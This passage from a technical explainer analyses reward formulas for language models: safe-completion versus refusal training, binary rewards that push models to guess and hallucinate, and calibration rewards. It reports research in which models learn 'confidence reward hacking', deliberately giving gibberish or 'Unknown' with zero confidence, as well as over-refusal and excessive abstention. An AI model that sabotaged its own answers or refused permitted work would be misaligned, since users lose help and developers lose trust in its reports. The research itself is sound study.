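Here $h$ is a helpfulness score and $s$ a safety score, each between 0 and 1. (This $h$ is not DPO's log-ratio.) A response that severely violates the safety policy has $s=0$ and gets no reward. A bare refusal is perfectly safe but has a low $h$, so it gets little reward. A refusal that gives a reason and suggests safe alternatives can get considerably more, because $h$ also counts indirect help.

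Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training in two otherwise matched models, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. They did not report refusal rates. The closest measure is a helpfulness scale from 1 to 4, applied only to safe responses, on which a bare refusal scores 1. On malicious prompts, the safe-completion model averaged more than one point higher, which they attribute to it giving cautions, alternatives and permitted information instead of hard refusals. A response can score 2 or 3 and still decline the request, so the result suggests fewer bare refusals but not necessarily more compliance.

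Safety improved on prompts with an unclear purpose and stayed about the same on benign and malicious ones. Human reviewers rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's responses to prompts about illicit behavior as safe, compared with 87 percent for the refusal-trained model. They found it more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30 percent.

This design does not separate the effect of the reward formula from the effects of other changes. The two models had the same architecture, amount of safety training and other post-training data, but the researchers replaced the refusal-oriented training with the whole safe-completion method. Its supervised examples teach three kinds of response (a direct answer, a partial answer within safety limits, and a refusal with suggestions) instead of two. OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit requests to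 allow general information that the old policy would have refused. Either change could reduce bare refusals without a new reward. The comparison between o3 and GPT-5 is even less controlled, since those models differ in architecture, data and general ability. To test the formula, researchers would have to keep the supervised examples and the policy fixed and change only the reward.

Such a test could also show whether multiplying the two scores weakens safety in borderline cases. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as being as helpful as possible while strictly following the safety policy, but with a product, greater helpfulness can make up for a mild violation. A detailed answer with $h=1$ and a mild violation, $s=0.6$, gets a reward of 0.6, while a fully safe alternative with $h=0.5$ gets 0.5. In the matched experiment, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained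 one on malicious requests about illicit activity, and its unsafe answers were generally less severe. This result would be expected from multiplying the scores, although the other changes could have had the same effect. A reward that dropped to zero for any violation would remove the incentive to give up some safety for a more helpful answer.

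## Right-or-wrong rewards and guessing

A verifiable reward gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so abstention, which means declining to answer out of uncertainty, scores the same as a wrong answer. A model trained on this reward may learn to make up an answer instead of saying "I don't know", which would be one source of the confident falsehoods that researchers call hallucinations.

### Why abstaining never beats a guess

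Suppose a user asks for a stranger's birthday and the model's training data never mentioned it. A random date is right about once in 365 tries, so guessing has an expected reward of about 0.003, while abstaining earns 0. A vague answer such as "sometime in autumn" also earns 0 because it fails a check for a specific date.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proves the general claim in a few lines, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, repeat the proof in a revised version of the same work, published in *Nature*. A binary grader gives every response either 0 or 1 and always gives abstentions 0. The model doesn't know which responses the grader will accept, but the grader accepts at least one. Let $q(r)$ be the probability, given what the model knows, that the grader accepts response $r$. Then

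$$\sum_r q(r)\ \ge\ \Pr(\text{the grader accepts at least one response})=1$$

The number of plausible responses is finite, so at least one has $q(r)>0$. Its expected reward is $q(r)$, which is more than the 0 for abstaining, so abstaining is never the best response.

The proof applies only to questions that have a right answer. If there is none, every response, including abstaining, earns 0. The scale of the reward doesn't matter. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns −1, guessing still has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

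This optimum is skewed, but the pressure toward it varies between questions. If a GRPO group contains eight random guesses at a birthday, there is about a 2 percent chance that any of them is right, and in the other 98 percent of groups every advantage is zero. On a question that the model gets right a quarter of the time, an abstention is usually in a group with a correct answer and gets the same advantage as a wrong answer, about −0.58 in the earlier example. Training should therefore discourage abstention mainly on questions where guesses sometimes succeed. Where guesses almost never succeed, it should do so mostly if the habit of guessing carries over from other questions.

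If the grader checks only the final answer, the reward also doesn't depend on how confident the answer sounds. "12 March" and "probably 12 March, but I'm not sure" earn the same reward.

### A penalty for wrong answers

The remedy in both versions of the paper keeps the reward of 1 for a correct answer, gives 0 for abstaining and subtracts $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. The threshold $t$ is how sure the model should be before it answers. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected score for giving it is

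$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t=0.75$ the penalty is 3, so a model that is 60 percent sure expects $0.6-0.4\times3=-0.6$ from answering and does better to abstain. A model that is 80 percent sure expects 0.2 and should answer. (The 2025 version lists a penalty of 2 for this threshold, which is a slip. A penalty of 2 would put the break-even point at two thirds.)

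A reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and $t$ for an abstention has the same effect. If $t = 0.75$ and an answer has a 60 percent chance of being correct, the expected reward is 0.6 for answering and 0.75 for abstaining.

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that several national exams have used. Kalai and colleagues add the idea of stating the scoring in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. The right confidence threshold for answering depends on the situation, since a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. If the threshold is hidden, a model that answers more often scores better under some penalties and worse under others. If it is stated, a single model can do best under all of them by adjusting how often it abstains.

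The remedy works only if the model can estimate how likely it is to be right. A model that is right 60 percent of the time but acts as if it were right 80 percent of the time will answer when $t=0.75$ and lose 0.6 points per question on average.

### How benchmarks favor guessing

Kalai and colleagues' argument mostly concerns how benchmarks are graded, not the reward used in training. Developers use benchmark scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms, so these choices can favor models that guess even if no training step uses a right-or-wrong reward. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has a ten-point scale on which an abstention might get 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors gets 5 or 6.

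The AI testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) makes the same point about the incentives of AI labs, but only for factual knowledge. In programming, for instance, an attempt that might not work can still be useful.

Two OpenAI models illustrate the problem on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues tested both with the plain questions and then with an added instruction that only correct answers count, so the model should make its best guess:

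| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Correct when told to guess | 21.8% | 20.2% |
| Wrong when told to guess | 76.7% | 79.3% |

o4-mini answers more of the plain questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, but it also gives almost four times as many wrong answers. If each error lost one point, GPT-5-mini would score −4.8 points per hundred questions and o4-mini −56.2. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini answers nearly every question and moves slightly ahead in accuracy. Its lower accuracy on the plain questions therefore came from abstaining rather than knowing less.

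Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple way to reduce hallucinations on four leading models of the time. Each model answered a question twice, compared the answers and abstained if they were inconsistent. Accuracy fell for all four, so a team that measured only accuracy would have rejected the method. GPT-5's accuracy, for example, dropped from 49 to 42 percent, but its score with a penalty of 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

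When the questions included the rubric, the method improved scores at every penalty level, including zero. With no penalty, it picked the better of two answers instead of abstaining, so that gain did not come from abstaining. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the method, so they would have done better by never answering.

None of these experiments trained a model. In a talk on *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, co-author Santosh Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical". The paper gives a good reason to expect that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward teaches guessing, but measuring the size of the effect requires training runs.

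### Adding a Brier term to the reward

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small pretrained model, with GRPO and no KL penalty. One set of runs used 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The other set used 15,000 mathematics problems from the Big-Math dataset.

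For each dataset they compared the ordinary right-or-wrong reward with one that adds a Brier term, a method they call RLCR:

$$R=a-(c-a)^2$$

Here $a$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the model's stated confidence. If the model reports its true chance $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is $p-p(1-p)=p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Under some other combinations of accuracy and confidence rewards, a model can get a higher reward by giving an answer that is less likely to be right.

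The table gives accuracy and expected calibration error, first on the kind of task used in training and then averaged over other tasks:

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HotpotQA** | | | | |
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
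| **Big-Math** | | | | |
| Before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| With Brier term | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

Ordinary training improved the model's calibration on the tasks it was trained for and worsened it on the other tasks, so Damani and colleagues' summary that it hurts calibration is true only of the other tasks. The HotpotQA figures suggest why. After ordinary training, accuracy and calibration error add up to 1, as they do when a model claims to be 100 percent sure of every answer. Before training, they add up to about 0.93. Stated confidence apparently rose from roughly 93 percent to 100 percent, while accuracy rose by far more, which narrowed the gap between them. On the other tasks, accuracy barely changed, so the extra confidence made calibration worse.

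During ordinary training with the right-or-wrong reward, the model never stated its confidence, and Damani and colleagues asked for it only at test time. The extra confidence is therefore a side effect of training on a reward that doesn't depend on confidence, and the formula's optimum doesn't require it.

The Brier term helped, but the RLCR model was also trained to write an analysis of its own uncertainty. Asking the ordinary model for the same analysis at test time lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model reached 0.09 even without the analysis. So the test prompt explains little of the gain. Training in stating confidence could explain more. A cleaner test would train both models to state a confidence but apply the Brier term to only one.

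These results are also about overconfidence, not directly about guessing. RLCR gives no credit for abstaining, and a wild guess is a perfectly good response under its reward if the model honestly reports 1 percent confidence. Damani and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark on which further training for reasoning often made models worse at abstaining.

### Training with the penalty itself

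In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) put Kalai and colleagues' penalty into the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 17,000 mathematics problems. For each problem, they drew a threshold $t$ at random between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt and subtracted $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer.

The model abstained more, but about equally often whatever threshold the prompt stated. Even at $t=0$, where wrong answers carry no penalty, it abstained so much that its accuracy often fell below that of a model trained with the ordinary reward. Wu and colleagues blame this failure on the noise from random thresholds.

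Another possible reason is the way GRPO scales rewards. In a group with one correct answer, one abstention and two wrong answers, the abstention has an advantage of −0.58 at $t=0$. At $t=0.99$ the penalty for a wrong answer is 99, so large that the correct answer and the abstention both have an advantage of about 1. Across many thresholds, the positive advantages for abstaining can outweigh the negative ones, and a model that hasn't yet learned to use the stated threshold would abstain more often. The failed run still shows that changing the reward for abstaining can change how often a model abstains, although the prompts changed too.

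Wu and colleagues then had the model state a confidence $c$ and applied the threshold afterwards, counting the response as an abstention whenever $c$ was below $t$. To keep the reward within bounds, they gave 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and $2t-1$ for an abstention, which leaves the break-even point at $t$. Averaging this reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

$$R=2ac-c^2=a-(c-a)^2$$

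This is the RLCR reward. A Brier term can therefore be read as Kalai and colleagues' penalty averaged over every possible threshold, so there is no need to choose one.

The second attempt succeeded. Wu and colleagues compared it with ordinary training on two sets of competition problems, using a smoothed version of the calibration error:

| | Accuracy, BeyondAIME | Calibration error | Accuracy, AIME 2024 | Calibration error |
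|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.1% | 0.63 | 59.0% | 0.33 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.1% | 0.56 | 70.5% | 0.22 |
| Averaged penalty | 39.5% | 0.18 | 75.5% | 0.03 |

Ordinary training also improved calibration here on the kind of task used in training. Accuracy and calibration error add up to about 0.92 both before and after training, so the model's stated confidence seems to have stayed the same while its accuracy rose slightly toward it. Unlike on HotpotQA, there is no sign that ordinary training made the model more confident. Both studies support the conclusion that a right-or-wrong reward does little to correct existing overconfidence.

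A confidence estimate was available during training. When Wu and colleagues treated the final prediction of PPO's value model as a confidence estimate, its calibration error on BeyondAIME was only 0.06. The ordinary reward doesn't encourage the policy to state this estimate.

Some of the improvement carried over to SimpleQA, which is unrelated to mathematics. The calibration error fell from 0.82 before training to 0.46 with the averaged penalty, while accuracy stayed at about 6 percent. An error of 0.46 is still very large. Wu and colleagues also report no SimpleQA result for the ordinary model's stated confidence, so the formula's effect on unfamiliar tasks remains unclear from their experiment.

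### Other causes of confident falsehoods

Language models produce falsehoods even before they are trained with right-or-wrong rewards. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining creates errors even if the training text contains none. A pretrained model implicitly classifies statements as valid or invalid by the probability it assigns them, and its rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate at this classification. For arbitrary facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, the rate of false answers should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20 percent of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthday questions wrong.

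The result applies to models whose probabilities match the training text reasonably well, which the pretraining loss encourages. Later training can teach a model to abstain instead. The right-or-wrong reward therefore better explains why hallucinations persist than how they originate.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, also attribute hallucination to gaps, noise and outdated facts in the training data. They argue that hallucination is mathematically inevitable, because for any list of models someone can construct questions that each of them gets wrong. But they count every output that differs from the true answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know", so their proof shows that no model can know everything, not that a model has to guess.

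Raters are another possible cause, since they can pass on a preference for answers that sound certain, just as they can for long ones. Damani and colleagues cite 2025 work by Leng and colleagues on overconfidence in models trained on human feedback. But raters can't explain the differences between the training runs above, because an automatic check set the rewards in all of them. Developers train commercial chatbots on both kinds of reward, which makes the two explanations much harder to separate in those models.

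*Why Language Models Hallucinate* reproduces OpenAI's plots of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions. The model's probabilities matched its accuracy well after pretraining, but less well in the finished model. The plots show that something in the later training damaged calibration, but not whether it was the raters, the data or the reward.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a large drop in guessing between two OpenAI models. Its AA-Omniscience test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the "hallucination rate" is the share it answers wrongly instead of abstaining. At the highest reasoning effort, the rate was 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51 percent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Astra's accuracy was also 4 points higher.

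A low rate isn't always a good sign, because a model that never answers has a rate of zero. The very small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* that month, at 1 percent. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67 percent. When a model abstains too often, users lose answers that would have been right. At $t=0.75$, a model that is 70 percent sure should abstain, and on such questions it withholds seven correct answers for every three errors it avoids. Avoiding those errors may be worth losing the correct answers when the question is about a medical dose, but not in a pub quiz.

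These gaps between models cannot be traced to a reward formula, because the developers have not published theirs. A penalty for wrong answers could have produced the drop from 92 to 51 percent, but so could new training examples of declining to answer, different raters, or a model that is better at recognizing what it doesn't know.

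## Confidence rewards that teach a model to stop answering

RLCR, the reward that Damani and colleagues tested, adds a Brier term to the usual reward for a correct answer. If a developer who cared only about calibration kept just the Brier term, a model could earn a perfect score by answering wrongly on purpose and stating zero confidence, even though the Brier score is proper.

In the earlier example, a model with a 70 percent chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.21 if it tries its best and honestly states 70 percent confidence. If it writes gibberish and states 0 percent, it earns 0, the highest possible reward. It could also earn 0 by answering correctly with 100 percent confidence, but few models can reliably do that, and any model can write gibberish. The guarantee of a proper score fails here because the model can change its own chance of being right.

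Damani and colleagues saw this problem when they trained a model on the Brier term alone. Its accuracy fell almost to zero, and it gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Applying the reward only to the part of the response that discusses uncertainty and states the confidence prevented the collapse, presumably because the reward then didn't push the model to change the answer itself. But calibration was noticeably weaker than with RLCR.

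### Three conditions for a safe reward

Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards have this flaw. In their setting, a model gives one answer and a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. A reward scheme is a pair of functions, with $f(c)$ as the reward for a correct answer and $g(c)$ as the reward for an incorrect one. The right-or-wrong reward has $f=1$ and $g=0$ at every confidence, while RLCR has $f(c)=1-(1-c)^2$ and $g(c)=-c^2$. If the true chance of being right is $p$, stating $c$ has an expected reward of

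$$E(c,p)=p\,f(c)+(1-p)\,g(c)$$

Tan and colleagues call a reward scheme "non-hackable" if it meets three conditions. Under "interpretability", higher confidence must raise the reward for a correct answer and lower it for an incorrect one. Under "proper scoring", stating $c=p$ must maximize the expected reward. Under "best effort", the expected reward of an honest model, $E(p,p)$, must always rise with $p$, its chance of being right. A weaker version of the definition allows ties, and the right-or-wrong reward meets it. Tan and colleagues also show that proper scoring implies interpretability, so a scheme needs to be checked only for proper scoring and best effort.

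A scheme that fails the best-effort condition rewards a model for sabotaging its own answers. Under the Brier score alone, a model that honestly states its chance of being right has an expected score of −0.24 when that chance is 40 percent, but −0.16 when it is 20 percent. A model with a 40 percent chance can therefore raise its score by writing gibberish half the time and always stating 20 percent, which is perfectly calibrated because it is then right 20 percent of the time. Writing gibberish every time and stating 0 percent scores even higher. Tan and colleagues call this "confidence reward hacking".

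Their main theorem reduces the conditions to checks that a developer can do by hand. As stated confidence rises, $f$ must not fall and $g$ must not rise, and their slopes must balance. At a confidence of 0.8, for example, a small increase in confidence must lower the reward for a wrong answer by four times as much as it raises the reward for a right one. Right answers are four times as common as wrong ones at that point, so the two effects cancel and the model has no incentive to overstate or understate its confidence.

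The remaining condition is that, at zero confidence, a correct answer must earn at least as much as an incorrect one. When the slopes balance, an honest model's expected reward changes with $p$ at the rate $f(p)-g(p)$, the difference between those two rewards. This difference never shrinks as confidence rises, so checking it at zero confidence is enough to ensure that it is never negative.

The Brier score alone fails this check because a correct answer given with zero confidence receives a reward of −1, while an incorrect one receives 0. RLCR barely passes because both answers receive 0 in that case.

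Tan and colleagues' theorem also proves that every scheme that passes is a weighted sum, over all thresholds, of the penalty rule for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues proposed, plus constants. These constants must favor correct answers at least as much as incorrect ones. RLCR gives more weight to low thresholds. Equal weights produce $f(c)=c$ and $g(c)=c+\ln(1-c)$, which Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid.

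### When giving up pays

Adding a reward for correctness removes the incentive to give up only if the calibration term is small enough. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and the Brier term has a weight of $k$. An honest model's expected reward is then

$$p\big[1-k(1-p)^2\big]-(1-p)\,k\,p^2=p-k\,p(1-p)$$

The first term on the right is the expected reward for correctness. The second is a penalty for uncertainty, which is highest at $p=0.5$ and zero when the model is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. A model that gives up and reports zero confidence earns 0.

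With $k=1$ (RLCR), the expected reward is $p^2$, so the model never gains by giving up. With $k=2$, it is $p(2p-1)$, which is negative when $p$ is below $0.5$, so the model scores higher by giving up on any question it is more likely to get wrong than right. Replacing the Brier term with the log score gives $p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which is negative when $p$ is below about 0.648.

| Chance of being right | Correctness + Brier | Correctness + 2 × Brier | Correctness + log score | Brier alone |
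|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 | −0.24 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 | −0.24 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 | −0.16 |

All four formulas reward honest confidence, and three of them also reward correctness. Under two of those three, the best policy on hard questions is still to give up.

### Training small models on the formulas

Tan and colleagues tested the theory on three small open models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E2B. They used two sets of mathematics problems, Big-Math and the harder DeepMath-103K, and two versions of HotpotQA. They used all four datasets only with Qwen2.5. They trained the Qwen models with Dr. GRPO and Gemma with DAPO, and left out the division by the standard deviation because it can itself cause overconfidence.

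For HotpotQA-Modified, the researchers removed passages much as Damani and colleagues had, but also graded each question's difficulty by how many relevant passages remained. Easy questions kept both, medium ones kept one, and hard ones kept neither, so on hard questions the model had to rely on what it already knew. The table shows Qwen2.5's results on this dataset. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 means that stated confidence doesn't help tell correct answers from wrong ones.

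| Reward | Accuracy, easy | Medium | Hard | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Correctness + Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| Correctness + log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| Brier alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.005 | – |

Training on the Brier score alone or the log score alone brought Qwen2.5's accuracy to nearly zero on all four datasets. Compared with training on correctness only, doubling the Brier term reduced accuracy by about 16 percent on easy questions, 45 percent on medium ones and 54 percent on hard ones. The log score, which has the higher threshold, reduced accuracy more at every level, and its relative effect was also largest on hard questions.

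Responses from the last step of training with the doubled Brier term show the same behavior. The model answered one question in all eight attempts, with a confidence of 60 or 70. It did not answer another in six of eight attempts, giving responses such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, and it never answered a third. Tan and colleagues hand-picked these examples to illustrate the pattern.

The usual measures of calibration, calibration error and AUROC, would not have revealed the problem, because both improved as the model answered fewer questions correctly. The model that answered nothing had the lowest calibration error. Average reward under the RLCR formula is a better guide because it also counts accuracy. It was 0.21 for the model trained on that formula, 0.17 with the doubled Brier term and 0.05 with the log score.

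The other two models mostly followed the theory. On the hard questions of HotpotQA-Modified, Qwen 3 declined to answer in 6 percent of responses after training on correctness only, 53 percent with the doubled Brier term and 66 percent with the log score. Gemma often declined to answer with the doubled Brier term, and its overall accuracy fell to 30 percent. Its accuracy was 42 percent with the log score, although the log score is riskier in theory.

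### Where the predicted failure did not appear

On Big-Math and standard HotpotQA, Qwen2.5 kept answering. With the doubled Brier term, its accuracy was 67.1 percent on Big-Math and 65.1 percent on HotpotQA, compared with 67.4 and 65.7 percent with the correctness-only reward. As predicted, the log score lowered accuracy on the hardest third of Big-Math and barely affected the easiest third, but the effect was small, with accuracy on the hardest third falling from 32.3 to 27.5 percent.

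The model's ability on each dataset may partly explain where it stopped answering. With the correctness reward, Qwen2.5 reached about two thirds accuracy on the two datasets where it kept answering, but only 42 percent on HotpotQA-Modified and DeepMath. A lower success rate means more questions on which giving up earns more reward than trying. Consistent with this, Qwen 3 reached 79 percent on DeepMath with the log score and declined to answer in fewer than 1 percent of responses.

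The success rate doesn't fully explain when a model stops answering. Qwen2.5 was right about a third of the time on the hardest third of Big-Math, so it should have given up on much of it, but its accuracy with the doubled Brier term was 31.9 percent, almost the same as with correctness only. A model also has to recognize which questions are hopeless. Missing passages are easy to notice in HotpotQA-Modified, but a mathematics problem may not look hopeless until the model has tried it.

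On DeepMath, by contrast, Qwen2.5 gave up on more problems than the optimal policy would. Its accuracy fell to nearly zero with both the doubled Brier term and the log score, although it could surely have learned to solve some of the problems with a probability well above 0.65. It may have given up before it could learn to solve them. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved only 16 percent of the problems, so giving up earned a higher expected reward on most of them. Once all eight responses in a group give up with zero confidence, every advantage is zero and training can't undo the habit. This can't be the full explanation either, since the model started at only 25 percent on Big-Math and didn't collapse there.

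The failure was also absent when Tan and colleagues gave the log score a weight of $1/\ln 202$, or about 0.19. The theory predicts this for the confidence values the model could use. In general, the log score fails the theorem's last check at any weight, because its penalty for a correct answer grows without limit as confidence approaches zero. But the model stated confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, which the code converted to a value between 1/202 and 201/202. At 1/202, a correct answer earns 0 and an incorrect one slightly less, so the scheme passes the check over this range. Accuracy on HotpotQA-Modified was 62.7, 42.0 and 20.9 percent at the three levels of difficulty, almost the same as with the correctness reward alone.

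### When a developer wants the model to give up

Tan and colleagues count "Unknown" as a wrong answer, but many users would prefer it to a guess when the relevant passages are missing. A doubled Brier term encourages much the same behavior as Kalai and colleagues' penalty with a threshold of 0.5. That behavior is a problem when the developer wants the model's best guess with a calibrated confidence. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model that lacks information should say so with full confidence or guess with almost none.

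They also describe how to build a scheme that permits giving up below a chosen cutoff $q$. The developer starts with a safe scheme and subtracts its values at the cutoff, which gives $f(c)-f(q)$ and $g(c)-g(q)$. An honest model's expected reward begins to rise at the cutoff, but this is not the point where answering beats giving up. Starting from RLCR, an honest model's expected reward becomes $(p-q)^2$, while the reward for giving up with zero confidence is $q^2$, so answering is better only when $p$ is above $2q$. A developer who wants the model to answer whenever it is more than 50 percent sure would set $q$ to 0.25.

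### From overconfident to underconfident formulas

Safe schemes can still differ in how they penalize errors in stated confidence. Suppose a model is right 70 percent of the time. Under RLCR, stating 90 percent and stating 50 percent both lower the expected reward by 0.04. Under the Brier-log hybrid, stating 90 percent lowers it by 0.130 and stating 50 percent lowers it by 0.047. Stating 70 percent earns the highest expected reward under both schemes, but under the hybrid, a model that is unsure of its own chances does better to err on the low side.

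Tan and colleagues arranged eight formulas by this asymmetry. RLCR is in the middle because it penalizes both mistakes equally. On one side is the Overconfidence-$k$ family, which penalizes overconfidence less than underconfidence. With $k=4$, the penalties for the two mistakes above are 0.018 and 0.024. On the other side are Underconfidence-$k$, which does the reverse, and the Brier-log hybrid. A larger $k$ moves a formula further from the middle, although they justify this part of the ordering only heuristically. The correctness-only formula is at the overconfident end because Overconfidence-$k$ approaches it as $k$ grows.

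The table shows average stated confidence minus accuracy after training, in percentage points. A positive number means that the model was overconfident.

| Formula | Qwen2.5, Big-Math | Qwen2.5, HotpotQA-Modified | Gemma 4, HotpotQA-Modified | Qwen 3, HotpotQA-Modified | Qwen 3, DeepMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32 | 55 | 59 | 38 | 45 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 18 | 23 | 39 | 33 | 10 |
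| Overconfidence-4 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 21 | 19 |
| Overconfidence-1 | 2 | 12 | 9 | 14 | 27 |
| RLCR | 2 | 6 | −6 | 15 | 6 |
| Underconfidence-1 | 2 | 8 | 9 | 14 | 35 |
| Underconfidence-4 | −4 | 6 | 2 | 16 | 7 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 1 | 5 | 2 | 18 | 6 |

In the first four columns, the ordering predicts the large differences well. Correctness only leaves the models most overconfident, followed by Overconfidence-1000. From Overconfidence-4 onward, the differences are small and often run opposite to the prediction, so there is little evidence that a formula's exact position near the middle matters. Most formulas on the "underconfident" side still leave the models slightly overconfident, which is compatible with the theory because the theory only ranks the formulas relative to one another.

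Qwen 3 on DeepMath is the clear exception, which Tan and colleagues attribute to formatting. With three of the formulas (correctness only, Overconfidence-1 and Underconfidence-1), more than half of the test responses had an invalid format, which lowered accuracy and made the model look more overconfident. These three formulas also have the largest numbers in that column.

Some discarded runs weaken the evidence further. In early runs of Qwen2.5 on HotpotQA-Modified with correctness only, RLCR and Overconfidence-1, the average stated confidence settled near 10 percent even as accuracy improved. The model often wrote that it was confident and then gave 10, so it had probably read the scale as 0 to 10. Tan and colleagues reasonably repeated these runs and used the new results. But the discarded runs were strongly underconfident with formulas from the middle and overconfident end of the ordering,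 which would suggest the opposite.

Formulas toward the underconfident end can also reduce accuracy. On DeepMath, Qwen2.5 reached 42.4 percent accuracy when rewarded for correctness only, 40.6 percent with RLCR and 26.4 percent with the Brier-log hybrid. Tan and colleagues suggest that these formulas favor low-confidence responses early in training, when the model is still overconfident. Such responses are less often correct, which leaves the model fewer correct answers to learn from.

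The size of the incentive to try may matter as well. On a question that the model has a 10 percent chance of getting right, an honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.1 with correctness only, 0.01 with RLCR and about 0.005 with the Brier-log hybrid. Giving up never earns more than an honest attempt under these formulas, but with RLCR and the hybrid it loses almost no reward on hard questions. This fits Qwen 3's behavior on the hard questions of HotpotQA-Modified. It declined to answer in 27 percent of responses before training, 25 percent after training with RLCR and 6 percent after training on correctness only.

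### Scoring rules for an agent

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) tested whether the choice between scoring rules matters when they have the same optimum. The tests used AI agents, which are models that carry out a task through a series of actions. At each step, the agent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, chose an action and stated how confident it was that the whole task would succeed. The tasks came from three text-based environments, including WebShop, a simulated online store.

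On WebShop, Hathidara compared six calibration rewards. The Brier, log and spherical scores are proper scoring rules. The other three were the distance between confidence and outcome, a reward for ranking successes above failures, and a reward based on decisions. All six gave an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.88, with overlapping margins of error. Training without a calibration reward gave 0.56, and the untrained model scored 0.50. Hathidara concluded that having a calibration term matters more than its form.

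This doesn't contradict Tan and colleagues, because AUROC measures only the order of the stated confidences. A model can learn to rank likely successes above likely failures even when trained with the plain distance, which isn't a proper scoring rule. On HotpotQA-Modified, Qwen2.5's AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.75 for every formula from Overconfidence-4 to the Brier-log hybrid. The form of the rule can change how high the stated confidence is while leaving the ranking almost the same. The WebShop test set also contained only about 20 successful steps, too few to detect modest differences.

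The WebShop experiment could not have shown an agent giving up on purpose, either. The model trained on recorded actions whose outcomes were already known and never acted on its own outputs, so it could not make a task fail. The reward also included a bonus for reproducing the recorded action.

Hathidara also trained agents that did act, in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. They didn't learn to fail on purpose: their success rate was 20 percent before training and 19 to 20 percent after it with all four calibration rewards. This agrees with the theory for the simplest of the four, which combined a reward for success with a Brier term of equal weight and a small bonus for avoiding extreme confidence. Under it, a better chance of success always raises the expected reward. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, although much of this came from the agents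 learning that they rarely succeed.

The way the training method computed advantages mattered more than the choice of scoring rule. On WebShop, Hathidara compared GRPO with RLOO, which scores each response against the average of the others in its group. With the same ranking reward, two GRPO runs reached AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.68, and two RLOO runs reached 0.80 and 0.88. Leaving a response out of its own average only rescales the advantages slightly, so most of the gap probably came from another difference between the methods.

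## Overconfident forecasts from dividing by the spread of rewards

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and RLOO does not, which may explain why Hathidara got better results with RLOO. The division puts the advantages for all questions on the same scale. Suppose a reward model scores the responses to one question between 2 and 8, and the responses to a second question between 4.9 and 5.1. Without the division, advantages for the first question would be about thirty times as large as those for the second.

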